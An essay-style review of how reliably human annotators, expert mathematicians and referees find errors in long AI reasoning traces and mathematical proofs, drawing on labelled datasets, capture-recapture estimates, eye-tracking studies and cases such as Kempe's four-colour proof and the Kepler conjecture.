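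The annotators in the study by Tyen and colleagues agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.979 and 0.998 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But Tyen and colleagues had picked tasks in which mistakes would be unambiguous. In the pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, physicists read solutions to much harder questions and named the same step only 43% of the time.

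Labels can be wrong even when annotators agree almost perfectly. Of the 300 arithmetic traces in BIG-Bench Mistake, 255 had a final answer marked wrong, but annotators found a mistake in only 238. So at least 17 traces have an answer marked wrong and no labelled mistake. Some of these answers may have been right but in an unexpected format, because the check required an exact match. Any of these traces whose answer was actually wrong probably contains an error that most of its readers missed.

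### A large set of long traces

DeltaBench, a large hand-labelled set that He and colleagues collected, has 1,236 long reasoning traces by three models on mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The traces average 4,418 tokens, and the longest has 13,246.

He and colleagues had GPT-4 group the steps into sections to keep the labelling manageable and because many steps were tiny or added little to the argument. The researchers then subdivided any section longer than 50 steps. The traces average 16 sections of roughly 200 words each. When annotators found an error in a section, they recorded the first wrong step, an explanation and a correction.

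The annotators were 74 people with master's degrees or doctorates in relevant subjects. Each trace had three annotators and two reviewers, and five more people spot-checked the whole set. Labelling cost about $15 per trace, or roughly $18,500 in total.

Unless wages were very low, the DeltaBench annotators probably read quickly. Even if all of the $15 per trace had gone to the three annotators, each would have earned $5 for a trace that takes about 14 minutes to read once and half an hour to check at the pace of Zhou and colleagues' students. Pandit and colleagues needed about two and a half hours of labour per solution, including three rounds of review. Their solutions averaged only nine steps, although the problems were harder.

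He and colleagues had different groups of annotators label some of the same material, calculated how consistent the groups were, and ordered revisions when consistency was too low. They did not publish the consistency rate, so we don't know how often two trained people reading the same 3,300 words marked the same section as wrong.

The labels show how much of a trace a reader could have skipped. Annotators judged 27% of the sections redundant, meaning they did not help the model towards the right answer, and about 68% of the model's reflections on its own work useless. These figures may not hold for all traces, because the annotators labelled traces that automated checks had selected as likely to contain errors.

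He et al. used the labels to test verifiers from early 2025. The table shows some of the verifiers' results for finding the sections that contain errors, averaged over traces.

| Verifier | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 57.2% | 37.4% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.9% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model | 30.3% | 35.0% | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 32.7% | 28.4% |
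| o1-preview | 27.9% | 30.6% | 27.0% |

GPT-4-turbo had the highest F1 of the models tested, at 40.8%. The reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview, did no better than ordinary language models. DeepSeek-R1 did 36% worse on its own traces than on other models' traces. Most verifiers were best at recognizing calculation errors and worst at recognizing a badly chosen strategy.

Critic models did well on traces of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens and markedly worse on traces of 4,000 to 7,000. Process reward models, which judge sections one after another, had scores that varied less as length increased but were lower overall. Those scores depended heavily on the cut-off for calling a section wrong. With a different cut-off, the Qwen model's F1 rose from 29.2% to 46.5%, above GPT-4-turbo's, though He and colleagues think the higher score overstates the model's ability because the new cut-off forces it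 to reject a fixed share of sections.

All of these verifiers are now well out of date. The table also has no row for people, because the human labels served as the answer key. Scoring each annotator against the final labels would have given an approximate human score.

### Estimating what two reviewers missed

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports how often reviewers of the CELS dataset disagreed, which makes it possible to estimate how much each of them found. The researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argue for both answers to 113 two-choice questions, so half of the arguments defended the wrong answer. The questions covered surgery, contract law, evidence law and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. The arguments averaged about 11 sentences. Experts flagged every sentence that seemed illogical, untrue, misleading or otherwise seriously wrong.

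In surgery, two reviewers both flagged 598 sentences, only one flagged another 479, and neither flagged the remaining 1,306. Reviewers who find nearly every flaw will produce nearly the same list, so the less their lists overlap, the more flaws both have probably missed.

To turn this into a number, suppose that every flag is right, that each reviewer finds the same share d of the flaws, and that the two work independently. If there are N flawed sentences, then on average

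both reviewers flag N × d²,

only one flags 2 × N × d × (1 − d), and

neither flags N × (1 − d)².

Setting the first expression to 598 and the second to 479 gives

d = 2 × 598 ÷ (2 × 598 + 479) = 0.71,

flaws missed by both = 479² ÷ (4 × 598) = 96.

Each reviewer would have found about 71% of the flaws, and together they would have found 1,077 of 1,173. Ecologists use this method, capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) applies it to two authors who each search for papers to include in a literature survey.

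The next table extends the calculation to all four subjects. The law questions had three reviewers each, so their formulas differ slightly, but the assumptions are the same.

| Subject | Reviewers | Flagged by two or more | Flagged by one | Share each reviewer found | Flaws that all missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lojban | 2 | 1,102 | 308 | 88% | 22 |
| Surgery | 2 | 598 | 479 | 71% | 96 |
| Contract law | 3 | 104 | 45 | 60% | 10 |
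| Evidence law | 3 | 92 | 58 | 53% | 17 |

The Lojban reviewers may have done best because they can usually check a claim about grammar against a rule. The law estimates are the least certain, since they come from five questions in each field.

### Testing the assumptions

Reviewers sometimes flag correct sentences, which makes it look as if they missed more flaws than they did. If each surgery reviewer wrongly flagged 10% of the correct sentences, the published counts would be consistent with each reviewer finding 86% of the flaws and both missing only about 16. About 287 of the 479 sentences flagged by only one reviewer would then be false alarms.

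Reviewers also sometimes disagree about the rules rather than the text. The second Lojban reviewer objected to 18 of the 48 questions, arguing that neither answer was grammatical. The first reviewer replied that Lojban speakers disagree about whether breaking the relevant rule makes a sentence ungrammatical.

The assumption of equal skill is doubtful too. The main surgery reviewer was a surgical resident, while the other was a general practitioner. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains that capture-recapture normally uses separate counts of what each inspector alone found, but the CELS table combines them. If one reviewer had made four fifths of the 479 single flags, that person would have found 86% of the flaws and the other 61%, leaving about 61 flaws that neither found. As long as the reviewers worked independently, any difference in skill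 would lower the estimate of 96 missed flaws.

The most doubtful assumption is that the reviewers found flaws independently. For five of the 55 surgery questions, the main reviewer was allowed to see the other reviewer's conclusions, which may have raised agreement slightly. A shared tendency to miss the same flaws probably matters more. If 584 of the flaws were easy, so that each reviewer found 90% of them, and 779 were hard, so that each found only 40%, the reviewers would produce exactly the published counts. But together they would miss about 286 flaws, three times the original estimate, and each would have found 61% of the total.

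Even a weak correlation between what reviewers find can distort an estimate of how many errors they all missed. In a worked example in *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021), a second search finds 60% of the items that the first one found and 50% of the others. If the searches are assumed to be independent, the estimated share of items that neither found is under 5%, but the true share is 12.5%.

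The surgery reviewers' real hit rate could therefore be well above or below 71%, and two reviewers are too few to estimate it reliably. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014), a study of software inspection, gives four as the minimum for suitable estimates. Still, in these examples each expert misses 14% to 39% of the flawed sentences in texts of about 11 sentences. A single expert would probably do worse on a trace of several thousand tokens, because the reader has to remember much more.

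### What more readers add

Adding readers catches more errors but also brings more false alarms. If three people each find 66% of errors and work independently, all three will miss a given error about 0.34 × 0.34 × 0.34 = 4% of the time, so together they will find 96%. In the table, each reader flags 66% of flawed traces and 20% of correct ones.

| When the group reports an error | Flawed traces reported | Correct traces reported |
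|---|---|---|
| One reader objects | 66% | 20% |
| Either of two readers objects | 88% | 36% |
| Any of three readers objects | 96% | 49% |
| At least two of three readers object | 73% | 10% |

Most of the gain disappears under majority voting, the rule that Tyen and colleagues used. Compared with a single reader, a majority of three halves the false alarms but raises the share of flawed traces caught only from 66% to 73%. To keep more of the 96%, a project could have readers discuss every objection and drop the mistaken ones, but this works only if a reader who alone noticed a real error can persuade the other two.

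Three readers will also find fewer than 96% of the errors if they tend to miss the same ones. Suppose that each reader finds 90% of the easier errors, which make up 60% of the total, and 30% of the harder ones. Each reader still finds 66% overall, but three together find 86%. If instead 30% of the errors are ones that none of the readers would notice, together they find at most 70%, and adding similar readers would not raise that limit. A project would then gain more from a reader with different training, or from one who recalculates the steps instead of rereading them.

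A reviewer who starts from a colleague's marks may check those marks carefully but pass over the unmarked steps. DeltaBench's three annotators and two reviewers therefore probably find fewer errors than five independent readers would.

### Errors that every reader missed

If every reader misses an error, they all agree that the step is correct. Agreement figures can't reveal such errors, and capture-recapture can only estimate how many there are. To measure them, a project has to include some items whose correct labels are already known.

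*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) tested how well an annotator could spot wrong labels on photographs. The annotator judged 30 control images whose labels the researchers knew to be right or wrong, and gave a definite answer on 29. The annotator never called a correct label wrong but accepted 29% of the wrong ones. The 29% is rough because there were so few controls, but it can be used to correct the main results. If the same annotator finds that 10% of labels in a collection are wrong, the real figure is probably about 14%.

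Software engineers have tested capture-recapture by comparing its estimates with the real number of defects. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), researchers put between 15 and 29 known defects back into each of four requirements documents before professionals inspected them. Nobody appears to have done the same with long reasoning traces. OpenAI's test questions for PRM800K come closest, but the answers to those questions were the OpenAI researchers' own judgments.

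Missed errors also distort verifiers' scores, because a real error that a verifier finds but the annotators overlooked is counted as a false alarm. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) used 100 mathematics papers in which they had labelled only the errors that the papers' authors had disclosed. They therefore treat the number of other objections the verifier raised as an upper limit on its false alarms.

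Some of a verifier's apparent mistakes come from differences in labelling rules. *LeanPRM* (2026) trained a verifier to reject the first step that lacks a justification, then tested it on PROCESSBENCH, which often accepts such steps. As training continued, the number of times the verifier objected before the labelled error rose from 158 to 379. The paper suggests that the difference in rules explains most of the verifier's shortfall, but does not test this.

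### Recent checks on labels

The direct way to find errors that annotators missed is to have new experts relabel a sample of the dataset. No known study has done this for PRM800K, BIG-Bench Mistake or DeltaBench and reported how many errors the first annotators missed. Chen and colleagues relabeled 13 DeltaBench traces in 2026, but to test software, not to check the original labels.

In Yeadon and colleagues' own data, physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions, and two language models separately labelled all 237 by debating. The physicists and the models agreed 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. When both named a step, they named the same one 51% of the time, compared with 15% for random choices. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

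They also checked the official answers to 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test for AI models, and judged 16 of those answers wrong or physically impossible. An annotator who relies on such an answer may look for a mistake in a correct solution or accept a flawed one.

Other 2026 projects have published agreement figures for long records of AI agents, in which a model takes many actions to complete a task. In *CodeTracer* (2026), two annotators independently labelled 15% of the records. Their agreement on which step caused the failure was 0.73 on kappa, a measure similar to Krippendorff's alpha. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports 0.91 for one group of records and 0.67 for another, whose records were longer and contained more code. This difference is consistent with people agreeing less about where an error lies in a longer text, though the second group may also have been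 harder in other ways.

The 0.67 probably overstates how often people agree, because *TRAJDEBUG* kept a record in that group only if at least two of three annotators had chosen the same step, and calculated agreement on the records it kept. Similarly, *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a set of reasoning traces about sound recordings, had two language models label the errors before people reviewed them. When the models disagreed slightly, up to three people labelled the trace, and the project discarded it if all three gave different answers.

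Readers sometimes cannot tell from the text whether a step is faulty. In *ARBOR* (2026), software flagged steps in long traces for faults such as needless repetition or abandoning a line of reasoning, and four annotators checked the flags. They confirmed 110 of the 176 flags on which they reached a decision. They could not decide from the text in about one in eight of the cases involving an abandoned line of reasoning.

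## Experiments on how mathematicians check proofs

Mathematicians check other people's reasoning for a living, so they should be among the best human readers of step-by-step arguments. In two experiments, 20 mathematicians judged three arguments that contained clear mistakes. They rejected the arguments in all 60 judgments, while first-year undergraduates rejected them in only 26 of 54. However, the arguments were only four to nine lines long, and the mathematicians agreed much less about arguments that were sound or merely incomplete.

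### Verdicts on short proofs

In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) had eight research mathematicians think aloud as they judged arguments in number theory, which was not their specialty. Weber presented four arguments as students' attempts to prove that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n, and four harder ones as submissions to an expository journal.

*Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012) reused the student arguments and one of the harder ones, and added an argument from calculus. Twelve mathematicians and 18 undergraduates at a British university read them on a screen while a device tracked their eyes. They could take as long as they liked, and the two groups did not differ significantly in total reading time.

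The table shows how many readers accepted each argument as valid.

| Argument | Mathematicians, 2008 | Mathematicians, 2012 | Undergraduates, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muddled algebra that ends where it began | 0 of 8 | 0 of 12 | 9 of 18 |
| Assumes what it sets out to prove | 0 of 8 | 0 of 12 | 11 of 18 |
| Relies on a false claim about primes | 0 of 8 | 0 of 12 | 8 of 18 |
| Skips a key theorem | 2 of 8 | 5 of 12 | 4 of 18 |
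| Sound but awkwardly written | 7 of 8 | 7 of 12 | 11 of 18 |
| Calculus argument with unstated assumptions | not used | 6 of 12 | 11 of 18 |

The undergraduates rejected the clearly flawed arguments 48% of the time and the sound one 39% of the time, so they could barely tell the difference. The mathematicians made no mistakes, but they judged only three texts, two of which had gross errors. Their result does not mean they would catch every wrong sign in a long calculation.

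Mathematicians also rejected the sound proof six times out of 20. Some objections were about style. One mathematician complained that the author had most of the ingredients but had not put them in the right order.

Inglis and Alcock asked participants only whether a proof was valid, not which line was wrong, and a correct judgment can rest on a bad reason. Weber describes an earlier study in which 13 mathematics students judged a flawed proof in real analysis. Six rejected it, but only two of them had a legitimate mathematical reason.

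### What an expert does at one line

One of Weber's harder arguments supposes that a number n leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. It then states, without giving a reason, that n is not a perfect square. To check that line, a reader has to:

1. notice that it needs a reason, unlike a definition or an assumption
2. work out what rule would justify it, which here is that no perfect square leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4
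3. decide whether the rule is true, and whether the author may use it without proof.

Researchers call the unstated rule a warrant. One mathematician tested the warrant with algebra. Any odd number has the form 2k + 1, and its square is 4(k² + k) + 1, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. Another mathematician squared 5, 6, 7 and 8, found remainders of 1, 0, 1 and 0, tried 24 as well, and accepted the line.

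In total, the mathematicians read 225 assertions that they could reasonably have challenged. They accepted 122 immediately and without comment, rejected 20 and could not decide about six. They accepted the other 77 after some initial doubt. For 15 of these they worked out what amounted to a proof, for 33 they gave an informal argument, and for 19 they relied on examples. The remaining ten explanations fitted no category.

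The mathematicians visibly proved only 15 of the 199 assertions they accepted, or about 8%. Many of the others were probably too obvious to need a proof, and some checking may have been silent. But a false line that looks routine could be accepted in the same way. A reader can also miss an error by supplying a good reason for a line that the author reached by a bad one. Even if the line is true, the author may use the bad reason again elsewhere.

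Testing by example is riskier still. Six times, a mathematician accepted a line after failing to find a counterexample, and twice after trying a single case. For example, the table includes the false claim that every number leaving remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does too. This holds for 5, 13 and 17 but fails for 9, whose only prime factor is 3.

Nine of the 24 such numbers from 5 to 97 break the rule. A reader who tested one at random would miss the error 63% of the time, and a reader who tested three would miss it 22% of the time. All 20 mathematicians rejected this argument, so they did better than random testing. But if a claim failed for only one number in a hundred, even ten random tests would miss the error about 90% of the time.

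### What the eye movements add

The undergraduates spent 55% of their reading time on formulas and the mathematicians spent 45%. The mathematicians gave more time to the words, which carry most of the logic. They also moved their eyes between lines more often, about 79 times per proof compared with 53 for the undergraduates. Most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines.

Inglis and Alcock suspected that the mathematicians were looking for warrants. To test this, they counted how often readers of the argument about primes looked from a line to the one before it and back. Mathematicians did this 14.9 more times at lines that needed a warrant than at lines that did not, compared with 5.0 more times for undergraduates.

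This evidence is weaker than it seems, because six of the transitions between lines needed a warrant and only two did not. If the counts are simple totals, a reader who looked back equally often at every line would still have more looks back at the transitions that needed a warrant, and the difference would be larger for anyone who moved between lines more. The mathematicians may have been looking for warrants, or they may just have reread more everywhere.

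### The dispute over skimming

Seven of Weber's eight mathematicians first worked out the structure of an argument, such as proof by contradiction, and then checked its lines. Several said they read a proof through for an overview before going back for the details. *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (Weber and Mejia-Ramos, 2011) combined those remarks with interviews with nine other mathematicians. It distinguished line-by-line reading ("zooming in") from modular reading ("zooming out"), in which the reader checks whether the large parts of a proof fit together.

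A reader who skims a proof for its structure should reach the last line early. On average, the mathematicians in Inglis and Alcock's study first looked at the last line after 50% of their reading time, and the undergraduates after 66%. The results were almost the same for a proof by contradiction with two cases, where an overview ought to be especially useful.

In a 2013 reply, Weber and Mejia-Ramos objected that averages hide differences between individual readings. From the individual readings, they concluded that half of the mathematicians had read through the calculus argument within the first 30% of their time. Inglis and Alcock, in *Skimming* (2013), answered that a stray glance at the last line could create that impression. One mathematician glanced at the last line after 0.6% of the reading time and did not return to it until 51%. They judged from the full record that the fastest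 first reading took around 30% of the reading time, which is too slow to call a skim.

The proofs were also very short, and readers may not need an overview of an eight-line proof. In *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, Inglis and Alcock (2018) therefore had ten mathematicians read research papers from their own fields. The papers ran from 4 to 53 pages, and the readings took between 17 and 65 minutes. None of the ten readings counted as a skim, which the researchers defined as the reader's attention reaching the last third of the paper within the first third of the reading time.

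By contrast, 92% of mathematicians surveyed by Mejia-Ramos and Weber had said that they often skim a proof in a respected journal before reading it line by line. With only ten readers, the true share who skim under this definition could be as high as about 30%, but 92% is not plausible. The ten were reading to write a summary, not to find errors. That may not matter much, since *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension* (Panse, Alcock and Inglis, 2018) found negligible differences in eye movements between the two purposes.

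The eye-tracking data suggest that mathematicians probably don't make a quick pass over the whole text, but they may still check its structure early. Weber's readers often recognized the structure from the opening assumption. For example, "suppose to the contrary" signals a proof by contradiction. After seeing that a student had started with odd numbers, one reader glanced down to make sure the even case was there too. Neither check requires reading to the end. Another possibility is that mathematicians use "skim" for something much slower. Inglis and Alcock suggest that some would describe an hour-long reading that way.

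### When experts disagree about a gap

Across both experiments, seven mathematicians accepted the student argument that skips a theorem, twelve rejected it and one could not decide. The argument goes directly from n × n = 3x to the conclusion that 3 divides n. This step is correct, because a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors. Weber's readers all saw that this theorem would fill the gap, but they hesitated because they did not know whether the student's class had already proved it.

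In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians whether a single argument from undergraduate calculus was valid. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Mathematicians who rejected the argument were more confident than those who accepted it, perhaps because a rejection can rest on one specific objection.

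Experts do agree about some arguments. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. According to Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), more than 98% accepted two textbook proofs and rejected an argument that relied only on examples. They were divided over a proof by picture and a proof that used a computer: 62% accepted one and 39% accepted the other.

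Two careful readers may likewise notice the same gap in a trace but give different verdicts because they disagree about whether it needed filling.

### Trust in the author

Six of Weber's eight mathematicians said they would check a colleague's proof differently from a student's. Four said they would be quicker to assume a dubious line was wrong if a student had written it. One explained that with a colleague's proof, they would assume the steps were probably correct and work hard to justify each one.

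Weber and Mejia-Ramos interviewed nine senior mathematicians. Six said they sometimes read journal proofs to check whether they were correct, and two said they generally assumed published proofs were correct. All nine read proofs for ideas they could use in their own research, and one considered this more important than checking. Greiffenhagen interviewed journal editors and found that mathematicians value refereeing but do not think it guarantees correctness.

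The dispute over skimming suggests that mathematicians may not describe their own reading accurately, which is a reason for caution about such interviews. In a marking task reported in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians evaluations of proof* (Davies, 2021), nine mathematicians evaluated six arguments of the kind found in an introductory course on proof. They judged identical arguments differently depending on the supposed author, though nine people are too few to show how large the effect is.

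### Refereeing proofs by AI

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten research problems whose solutions nobody had published. The systems produced 39 proofs of at most 12 pages each. In June 2026, about 30 mathematicians refereed them at a two-day meeting. Two or three experts judged each proof, and each referee had little more than half a day per proof. Each proof had a random animal name, so referees did not know which system had written it.

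At least one system produced an acceptable proof for seven of the ten problems. Referees repeatedly noted that the proofs covered routine parts in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest steps. Some proofs called a key claim standard without justifying it, or cited papers that did not contain the result. A reader who divides attention evenly across such a proof will mostly be checking the parts where errors are least likely.

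The ratings were the referees' own judgments, so the project cannot show how many errors they missed. However, Abouzaid said that one of the main findings was "how hard it is to check these solutions", according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. The referees also read finished proofs rather than reasoning traces.

### Applying these findings to reasoning traces

For short arguments, expertise mattered far more than reading time. The undergraduates took about as long as the mathematicians but still accepted half of the flawed arguments. Someone reading a trace about an unfamiliar subject is closer to the undergraduates' position, and taking longer may not help much.

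Experts would also need a lot of time to check a long trace. The eye-tracking figures imply that the mathematicians spent about 13 minutes on six proofs, or 19 seconds per line. At that pace, one of the 156-sentence traces that Chen and colleagues studied would take about 50 minutes. Harder material takes longer. Five of Weber's mathematicians got through only two of the harder arguments, 29 lines in all, in the 45 minutes allowed. At that rate, the same trace would take roughly four hours, although thinking aloud probably slowed the mathematicians down.

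Some expert habits may work less well on a trace. Comparing a line with the one before it is useful in a proof because the author has removed the failed attempts. In a trace, the previous line may belong to an attempt that the model is about to abandon, and the reason for a step may be hundreds of lines earlier. The reader has to work out which earlier lines still apply before looking for a step's justification. The opening assumption is also a poorer guide to the structure of a trace, because the model may change its method halfway through.

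A model is neither a colleague nor a student, so readers have to decide how much benefit of the doubt to give it. If they treat it as a trusted colleague, they may fill gaps in its argument with reasoning the model never used, and so repair a faulty argument without noticing. Readers who treat it as a student will catch more of these gaps but also reject more sound but unusual steps. Researchers could measure the difference by giving mathematicians the same trace and telling some that a leading model wrote it and others that a weak one did.

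## Errors that referees missed in long mathematical proofs

Some errors in published proofs have survived for a decade or more, even though many experts read the proofs, often because their own research depended on them. The proofs in the best-documented cases range from eight pages to several hundred. They are finished and have no false starts, so a raw reasoning trace of the same length would probably be harder to check.

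### Kempe's two colour swaps

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published an eight-page proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. It stood unchallenged for eleven years, according to Theorem of the Day, a website about famous theorems. In 1890 Percy Heawood showed that the argument fails.

Kempe removed one country from the map, coloured the rest and put the country back. Every map has a country with five neighbours or fewer, so he could always choose one of those. If its neighbours used only three colours, he could give it the fourth. If they used all four, he had to recolour part of the map first.

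To do this he used chains. A chain is a connected group of countries in just two colours, say red and green, that includes every red or green country bordering the group. Swapping the two colours throughout a chain never gives neighbouring countries the same colour.

The proof is correct when the removed country has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in order around it. If the red and green neighbours lie in different red–green chains, swapping the colours in the red neighbour's chain turns that neighbour green and frees red for the removed country. If they lie in the same chain, the chain and the removed country form a closed loop with the blue neighbour on one side and the yellow one on the other. The blue neighbour's blue–yellow chain can't cross this loop, so swapping its colours frees blue.

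With five neighbours, one colour appears twice, for example in the order red, blue, green, yellow, blue. A single swap frees red unless a red–green chain joins the red neighbour to the green one and a red–yellow chain joins it to the yellow one. When both chains exist, Kempe made two swaps. The first turns one blue neighbour yellow, and the red–green chain stops this swap from reaching the yellow neighbour. The second turns the other blue neighbour green, and the red–yellow chain stops this swap from reaching the green neighbour. No neighbour is then blue.

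Each swap is safe by itself, but the first can spoil the second. The first swap turns some yellow countries blue, which may break the red–yellow loop. The second blue neighbour's blue–green chain may then reach the green neighbour. If it does, the second swap turns the green neighbour blue, and the removed country still has neighbours in all four colours.

A reader who tests each swap separately will approve both. The argument falsely assumes that the second swap is still safe after the first, and this assumption is easy to leave unstated. The argument also closely resembles the correct one for four neighbours, which readers had just followed.

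### Two errors in Voevodsky's work

In *Univalent Foundations*, a lecture on why he had turned to computer proof checking, the 2002 Fields medallist Vladimir Voevodsky (2014) described two long-lived errors of his own.

One error was in a paper Vladimir Voevodsky wrote in 1992–93, which supported much of his later research. Several groups studied the paper in seminars and used its results. In 1999–2000 Voevodsky lectured on the material while Pierre Deligne, another leading mathematician, took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that the lemma could not be saved as stated. A weaker and more complicated lemma was enough for all the applications.

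Voevodsky saw this as part of a pattern in which mathematicians rarely check a technical argument closely when they trust its author and it looks like arguments they know to be right. Kempe's proof also looked like a correct argument.

The other error was in a paper that Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published around 1990. In 1998 Carlos Simpson released an argument implying that the paper's main theorem was false. Simpson did not identify the faulty step, so the mistake could have been in either paper, and Voevodsky continued to believe his own was correct until the autumn of 2013.

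### The Kepler referees

The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. Referees had reason to be careful, because a journal had published another mathematician's 100-page proof in 1993 and readers soon found errors in it.

Hales's proof consisted of 250 pages of argument and more than three gigabytes of computer code and data, according to the mathematics magazine Plus. At 400 words a page, the text alone would be as long as about 30 of the traces that He and colleagues collected. Twelve experts began reviewing the proof for the *Annals of Mathematics* in 1999 and gave up after four years. "We failed," said Robert MacPherson, an editor of the journal. The chief referee reported being 99% certain that the proof was correct, but the panel could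 not certify it.

According to an account published by Cambridge University Press, the referees checked many parts carefully and found no errors in them, but they lacked the time and energy to check everything. The 99% was therefore the chief referee's degree of belief after a partial check, and nobody had measured how often such beliefs are right.

Hales responded by starting a project to write the whole proof in a form that a computer could check, and finished it with a large team in 2014. The computer check confirmed the theorem, but *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, written as part of the project, lists errors in the original published text.

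### Errors that Lean exposed

Writing a proof in Lean requires justifying every step, which can expose errors that referees missed. In December 2026, Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* released a large collection of research papers that the company's AI had rewritten in Lean. The Lean version of one, a refereed 2018 paper by Noam Zeilberger, revealed a faulty step in the proof of a lemma and included an easy fix.

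Zeilberger (2026) wrote in a public post that both the mistake and the correct reasoning were "obvious in hindsight". The lemma was true, and Zeilberger suspects that the referees believed it and so read the passage slightly too quickly. This is a guess, since the referees have not given their own account, but it matches the experiments in which people objected less to reasoning that reached the conclusion they expected.

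An error can also be an omission. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) describes a 60-page manuscript whose reviewer advised the author to rebuild the argument in Lean. The reviewer "did not know where the error was", and neither did the author. Lean verified large parts of the argument, leaving a single claim that the whole result depended on. Once this claim was isolated, the author could see that the manuscript contained no proof of it.

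Some errors are invisible to anyone who reads only one paper. *FormaTheoria* (2026), a project to formalize the literature on finite simple groups, lists the defects that such work has to deal with. These include mistakes in theorem statements and proofs, as well as cases where two sources use the same name for different objects and a third treats the objects as identical. A similar error can occur within a long trace if the model uses one letter for two quantities several thousand words apart.

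### What referees do and how long they take

Journals generally ask referees whether a result is new, interesting and correctly proved. Referees, who are usually unpaid volunteers, largely decide for themselves how closely to check the proof.

Referees sometimes catch serious errors. In 1993 a referee's questions about Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem led him to find a gap that took about a year to repair. But authors do most of the checking. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Univalent Foundations* reports Voevodsky's estimate that a mathematician's work is 5% creative insight and 95% self-verification.

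A review of a long paper often takes many months and sometimes years, but the manuscript sits unread for much of that time. The number of hours spent reading would be a better guide to how thorough a review is. The referees at the First Proof meeting in June 2026 had little more than half a day for each proof of up to 12 pages. At that pace, one person could read the 250 pages of the Kepler proof in about two weeks, yet twelve people failed to finish checking it in four years. The time needed depends far more on the difficulty of the argument, and in this case on the computer code, than on the page count.

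Referees also have more to read every year. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, notes that the preprint server arXiv received 284,486 new papers across all subjects in 2025, 53% more than in 2022. Submissions in the first nine months of 2026 were 30% higher than in the same months of 2025.

### Why nobody knows the error rate

Counting errata and retractions sets only a rough lower limit on how many published papers contain errors. A correction appears in print if the paper has an error, someone notices it, and the author or journal then acts:

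share of papers corrected = share with an error × chance that someone notices × chance of a printed correction.

Suppose that journals correct 1% of their papers, and that half of the errors anyone notices lead to a printed correction. The same 1% correction rate would then mean that 4% of papers contain an error if readers notice half of all errors, or 20% if they notice a tenth.

Such counts miss errors in papers that few people read closely, mistakes that specialists know about but never report, and mistakes that authors quietly fix in a later paper. But they include harmless typing errors.

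Preprint servers keep every version of a paper, so they preserve some corrections that journals never print. *K2-Horizon* presents a test for language models built from changes that authors made to their own preprints, and Barkallah and colleagues drew their 100 flawed papers from the same kind of record. Both projects searched for papers with known errors, so neither measures how common errors are. Corrections are also missing for mistakes that authors never learned of.

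Formalizing papers regardless of whether anyone suspects an error would avoid that problem. The closest attempt so far is *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), which translated 50 theorems from one of the field's most selective journals into Lean. Seven of the 50 theorems were false as printed because an assumption was missing. Most of the missing assumptions were trivial, and a specialist would probably have supplied them without noticing. The project examined only the statements, so it gives no error rate for the proofs.

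Google DeepMind's collection is far larger. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026) reported that the collection covers about 28,000 papers and that 1,109 records carry a label meaning "key result falsified". That share, about 4%, is not an error rate. According to the collection's documentation, a mismatch does not mean the paper is wrong, because the AI may have mistranslated the theorem. The label could also miss errors like Zeilberger's, where a step was wrong but the result was true.

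### Proofs written by AI in 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. Proofs rely on other proofs, and Voevodsky had already warned in Quanta Magazine (2015) of "a danger of an accumulation of mistakes".

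Three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) were withdrawn, but this counts only problems found within a day. If two or three experts spent half a day on each manuscript, as at the First Proof meeting, refereeing them all would take about 900 working days of expert time. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026), written before the release, states that AI-written proofs are often wrong, typically in very subtle ways, and argues that mathematicians who report such proofs should supply a version that software can check.

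About 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts came with some Lean code, but none of the three it withdrew did. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog about Lean, warns that the code alone is not enough to establish whether a paper is right. By 12 November, nobody had systematically run the tests needed to check the manuscripts.

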